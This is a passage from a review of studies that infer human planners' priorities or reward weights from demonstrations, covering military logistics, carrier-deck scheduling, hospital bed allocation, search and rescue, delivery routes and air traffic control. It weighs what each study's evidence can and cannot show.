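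LEAP first modelled the expert's priorities as a strict order instead of a weighted sum. A strict order ranks two plans by the most important feature and uses the next feature only to break a tie. In the five-plan instance, someone who puts time first picks A and someone who puts risk first picks C, so no strict order leads to B.

In return, a strict order needs very few answers. One example is a cargo flight from Norfolk, Virginia, to Djibouti, with four possible plans:

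| Plan | Hours late | Crew | Rest stops | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Augmented | Reasonable | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Augmented | Preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | Augmented | Reasonable | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | Basic | Undesirable | 44 |

Unless the choice was a mistake, an expert who chooses plan 3 over plan 2 must rank lateness above both rest stops and flying hours, because plan 3 is better only on lateness. LEAP's learning algorithm assumes consistent answers, and it is guaranteed to find a correct order only when there are no errors or ties.

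The expert who advised the project found strict orders too rigid, since they could delay cargo for days to save five minutes in the air, so the team added exceptions. In one, flight time is ignored if saving less than half an hour of it would cause a delay of more than 24 hours. A weighted sum that counts an hour of flying 48 times as heavily as an hour of delay would make the same choice in all such cases. LEAP used the expert's reorderings to learn when to make exceptions, then let the expert set the thresholds directly, because the team expected a long series of test questions to be frustrating.

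The published results come from automated experiments in which the researchers gave LEAP the priority orders. They compared its plans with those of the unmodified planner on five missions. On three, LEAP's best plan always ranked first, sometimes in a tie. On the other two, its plans differed from the unmodified planner's only when flight time was the top priority. Yaman and colleagues also mention evaluations with experts but leave out the details for lack of space. The automated experiments therefore show that LEAP can steer a planner towards known priorities, but they do not measure how accurately it learns an expert's priorities.

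### One person playing two styles

In *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations*, Michini and How used inverse reinforcement learning to schedule refuelling, launches and landings. One of the two researchers served as the "expert" and played a computer game of the deck ten times cautiously and ten times riskily. In the cautious games, the expert refuelled aircraft fully before launch and gave priority aircraft the first landing slot. In the risky games, the expert launched aircraft without refuelling them and mostly ignored priority.

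The reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as the number of aircraft at each fuel level and at each location. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in any situation. For each style, the method searched for weights whose best policy would produce the same average feature values as the recorded games in that style.

With four aircraft, the policy learned from cautious play landed the priority aircraft first almost every time it had the option, while the policy learned from risky play did so about half the time. When the landing strip failed three times as often as normal, the risky policy lost far more aircraft than the cautious one. The player's own risky play also lost far more, so the fit had reproduced the style's main weakness along with the style.

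The match was weaker with eight aircraft. For three features (the numbers of aircraft parked, refuelling and queuing to land), the learned averages differed from the demonstrated ones by a mean of 0.022 with four aircraft and 0.039 with eight. The averages ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3. Michini and How suspect that the solver caused the weaker match, because the larger problem was too big to solve exactly. If so, someone who saw only the mismatch could easily attribute the solver's errors to the player.

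The researchers knew which games belonged to which style, so the study doesn't test whether a method could discover the two styles. One person acting out two styles is also probably more consistent than two real deck officers would be.

### Predicting an expert's next decision

*Apprenticeship scheduling* avoids estimating weights. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that experts can usually name the features they consider but struggle to explain how they combine them.

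Whenever an expert takes an action, the method compares it with every available action the expert passed over. It subtracts the other action's features from the chosen action's features and labels the result "better", then labels the reverse difference "worse". A decision tree learns to distinguish the two. To schedule a new problem, the method picks the action that wins the most comparisons, and a second classifier decides whether to act or wait. The tree can apply different rules in different circumstances, and training it does not require solving the forward problem.

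In the first test with people, 35 players with varying expertise played 311 games across 45 scenarios of a training game, deploying decoys to defend a ship against missiles. The researchers dealt with error mainly by selecting successful games. They kept 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile, then trained on one successful game from each of 15 scenarios and tested on the sixteenth.

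Over the 16 test scenarios, the learned policy scored 87,540 on average, compared with 74,728 for the players. It beat the players' average score in 12 of the 16. Gombolay and colleagues report p < 0.011 for this result, but that figure matches the probability of winning at least 13 scenarios by chance. The probability of winning at least 12 is 3.8%, which is still below their 5% threshold. The comparison favours the policy because the policy learned only from successful games, while the players' average included failed ones.

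The second test used a simulation of a Boston hospital's labour ward. Seven nurses who normally allocate beds and staff made more than 3,000 decisions in two and a half hours of play. The researchers pooled these decisions to train one tree, then used it to advise 15 other nurses. These nurses accepted 114 of 129 recommendations that the tree rated best (88%) and rejected 112 of 127 that it rated worst (88%).

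Telling the best option from the worst is much easier than choosing between two good ones, so we can infer little about fine trade-offs from the 88% figures. We also don't know how often the nurses would have agreed with one another. Some rejections happened because the features didn't include one room's cardiac monitoring equipment, so the tree sometimes recommended another room for a patient with a heart condition. The researchers learned about the equipment only when nurses told them.

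### Improving on the experts

A policy that copies experts also copies their mistakes, so Gombolay and colleagues combined it with an exact solver in a system called COVAS. The learned policy first builds a complete schedule. The solver then uses that schedule's objective value as a bound, which lets it skip large groups of schedules that cannot do better.

In the missile game, COVAS found optimal solutions 6.7 times as fast as the solver alone, on average. It was 3.1 times as fast at finding a solution better than the human expert's. After training on attacks with 10 missiles, it also sped up the search in attacks with 20 missiles by a factor of 9.5.

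COVAS can improve on the players because it doesn't infer from them what counts as a good plan. In a shorter paper with the same title, Gombolay and colleagues define the objective as a weighted sum of decoy costs, the time missiles spend tracking decoys, and the number of missiles diverted, with weights fixed in advance. A poor demonstration can therefore slow the search without changing which schedule is optimal.

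That makes COVAS robust to human error, but someone still has to choose the weights, which was the original problem. The shorter paper used only the best game from each of 40 scenarios for training. It leaves learning from noisy demonstrations to future work and suggests giving less reliable players less influence.

### Schedulers with different habits

One tree for everyone has the same problem as one set of weights for everyone. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) therefore give each demonstrator an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes their habits. A shared tree takes the embedding and the features of the situation as inputs. Training adjusts the tree and the embeddings together, and an extra term in the loss encourages embeddings that a second model can recover from the person's actions.

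A new person's embedding starts at the average of the known people's embeddings and changes after each observed action, while the tree stays fixed. People with similar habits can end up with similar embeddings, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a number of groups.

The test closest to human planning used a taxi problem in which a driver decides where to look for passengers and how long to wait. Paleja and colleagues collected 70 decision trees that people had made for this task, then generated trips by following them. Their method predicted 88.2% of actions correctly. Two other methods, one that treated all drivers as one person and one that grouped the drivers before learning from each group, both predicted 76.2% correctly. The researchers suggest that these methods learned only the most common behaviour.

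Most of the improvement seems to come from knowing whose rules produced the trip. An ordinary decision tree predicted 74.9% of actions, and adding the learned embeddings as inputs raised this to 87.9%. In a simulated scheduling problem with two workers and 20 tasks, the same addition raised an ordinary tree's accuracy only from 32.4% to 32.9%, although the full method reached 96.1%.

In the taxi trips, which the paper describes as real-world data, people supplied only the rules and a computer followed them. The trips therefore contain real differences between people but not the slips a person would make while driving, so they are well suited to studying disagreement but much less suited to studying error.

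### Ten search-and-rescue experts

In a more recent study, *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) tested RINAO, an interface for directing uncrewed aircraft, with ten public-safety experts who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. Each expert planned a search for a missing backpacker across about 39 square kilometres of wilderness. The researchers fitted weights to the experts' inputs, then asked the experts about their priorities.

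RINAO computes each map cell's value as a weighted sum of features such as trails, streams, buildings and tree cover. Experts could mark points to visit or avoid, give features priority, and add instructions such as "Go north of" an area they had drawn. The system then estimated separate weights for each expert.

The error model assumes that the expert makes a Boltzmann choice between marking a cell to visit and marking it to avoid. It also includes a tremble, which is a fixed 10% chance that the expert meant the opposite of what they marked. The researchers tuned this 10% by hand using earlier data, so it does not measure how often the ten experts made mistakes.

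The comparison method was a maximum-margin form of inverse reinforcement learning that learned from flight paths the experts drew. The table gives average results for both methods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

| Measure | RINAO | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with features the expert listed unprompted | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
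| Match with the expert's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Agreement on choices between pairs of routes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Value of the expert's own route, relative to the system's | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Error in ratings of 21 locations (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

A perfect score on each of the first four measures is 1, so neither method came close to matching the experts' stated priorities. Under RINAO's fitted weights, the route an expert considered ideal collected only 45% of the value of the route the system planned. Some experts cared about peaks and ridges, which were not among the features.

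RINAO's clearest advantage is in the location ratings, but it is hard to interpret because the measure divides each squared error by the method's own uncertainty estimate. A lower score can therefore come from higher uncertainty estimates as well as from smaller errors.

RINAO needed much less user input than the baseline. It used about 1.6% as many map points and took 1.7 seconds instead of 14. One expert said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow." Asking people directly about places may therefore avoid some of the error caused by having them draw complete plans.

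The experts also used the interface very differently. One entered 190 points, while another entered six and preferred to plan individual flights in detail. Ray and colleagues fitted each person separately, so the expert who entered 190 points could not dominate the others, as could happen in a pooled fit.

### When a longer route is not a mistake

The largest civilian test uses routes driven by Amazon's delivery drivers. Amazon released the routes for a contest to predict the order in which drivers would visit their stops. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues later applied inverse optimization with a version of the augmented suboptimality loss, and their model's score ranked second against the 48 final-round entries.

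Holani and colleagues found that drivers often depart from the shortest route, for instance by finishing one group of zones at a time. An analyst who modeled only travel costs would see thousands of small mistakes and might conclude that the drivers were careless, even though the deviations are systematic.

The drivers may know things the map leaves out, such as where they can park or which entrance is open. Finishing a group of zones may also make it easier to find parcels in the van. Or the pattern could be a habit that wastes fuel. A prediction contest can't separate these explanations, because an entry scores well by copying the pattern whatever its cause. An analyst who wants to improve the routes would have to ask the drivers or try the shorter routes on the road.

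Air traffic is a clearer case, because published procedures explain some of the detours. In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) fitted a planner to three days of landings at Seattle-Tacoma airport, using the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. They divided the airspace into cells by position, altitude and heading, and scored each path by adding its length to a penalty for each cell it crossed. Training lowered the penalties where real aircraft flew and raised them where only the planner's aircraft did.

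A planner that minimised only path length cut across the usual arrival routes. With the learned penalties, it followed the real paths closely, apart from small oscillations in altitude. The detours that looked wasteful under the length-only model were mostly the airport's standard arrival routes.

However, so many separate penalties can reproduce almost any regular traffic pattern without showing whether aircraft avoid a cell because of terrain, noise rules or a controller's habit. The penalties would also be of little use at another airport. Tolstaya and colleagues pool all the landings into one map, which hides any differences between controllers.

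### What the studies can tell us about weights

None of these studies gave people numerical weights, asked them to plan according to those weights, and then tried to recover them. The table shows what each study used instead.

| Study | Source of demonstrations | Main check | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaman and colleagues | Expert advice; automated tests | Rank of plans under given priorities | Not studied |
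| Michini and How | One researcher, two styles | Features of the recorded games | Separate fits by style |
| Gombolay and colleagues, missile game | 35 players | Game score | Pooled |
| Gombolay and colleagues, hospital | 7 nurses | Acceptance by 15 other nurses | Pooled |
| Paleja and colleagues, taxi | 70 human-made decision trees | Next action | Personal embeddings |
| Ray and colleagues | 10 experts | Stated priorities, routes and ratings | Separate fits |
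| Tolstaya and colleagues | Controllers at one airport | Match with real landings | Pooled |

The carrier-deck study comes closest to having ground truth about planning style, because the player decided beforehand whether to be cautious or take risks. The search-and-rescue study comes closest for individual priorities, but it relies on the experts' own accounts. At least one expert listed footprints as important even though the map didn't include them, so a low score may partly reflect confusion about the question.

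Good predictions are limited evidence that a model has recovered planners' weights. Apprenticeship scheduling predicts decisions without estimating weights, and the Amazon contest scores models on how closely they match drivers' routes, even if what they minimize doesn't reflect drivers' preferences.

Only the taxi study had enough different planners to test a model of disagreement, and its trips contain no human slips. The laboratory study of 203 choosers did include slips, but its participants divided money instead of planning missions. The missile game may be the best existing source for studying disagreement and slips together. Its players averaged about nine games each, and each scenario appeared in about seven games on average, so some players should have faced the same attack. An analyst could compare those players and, if some of them faced the attack more than once, also estimate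 how much each player varied from one attempt to the next.
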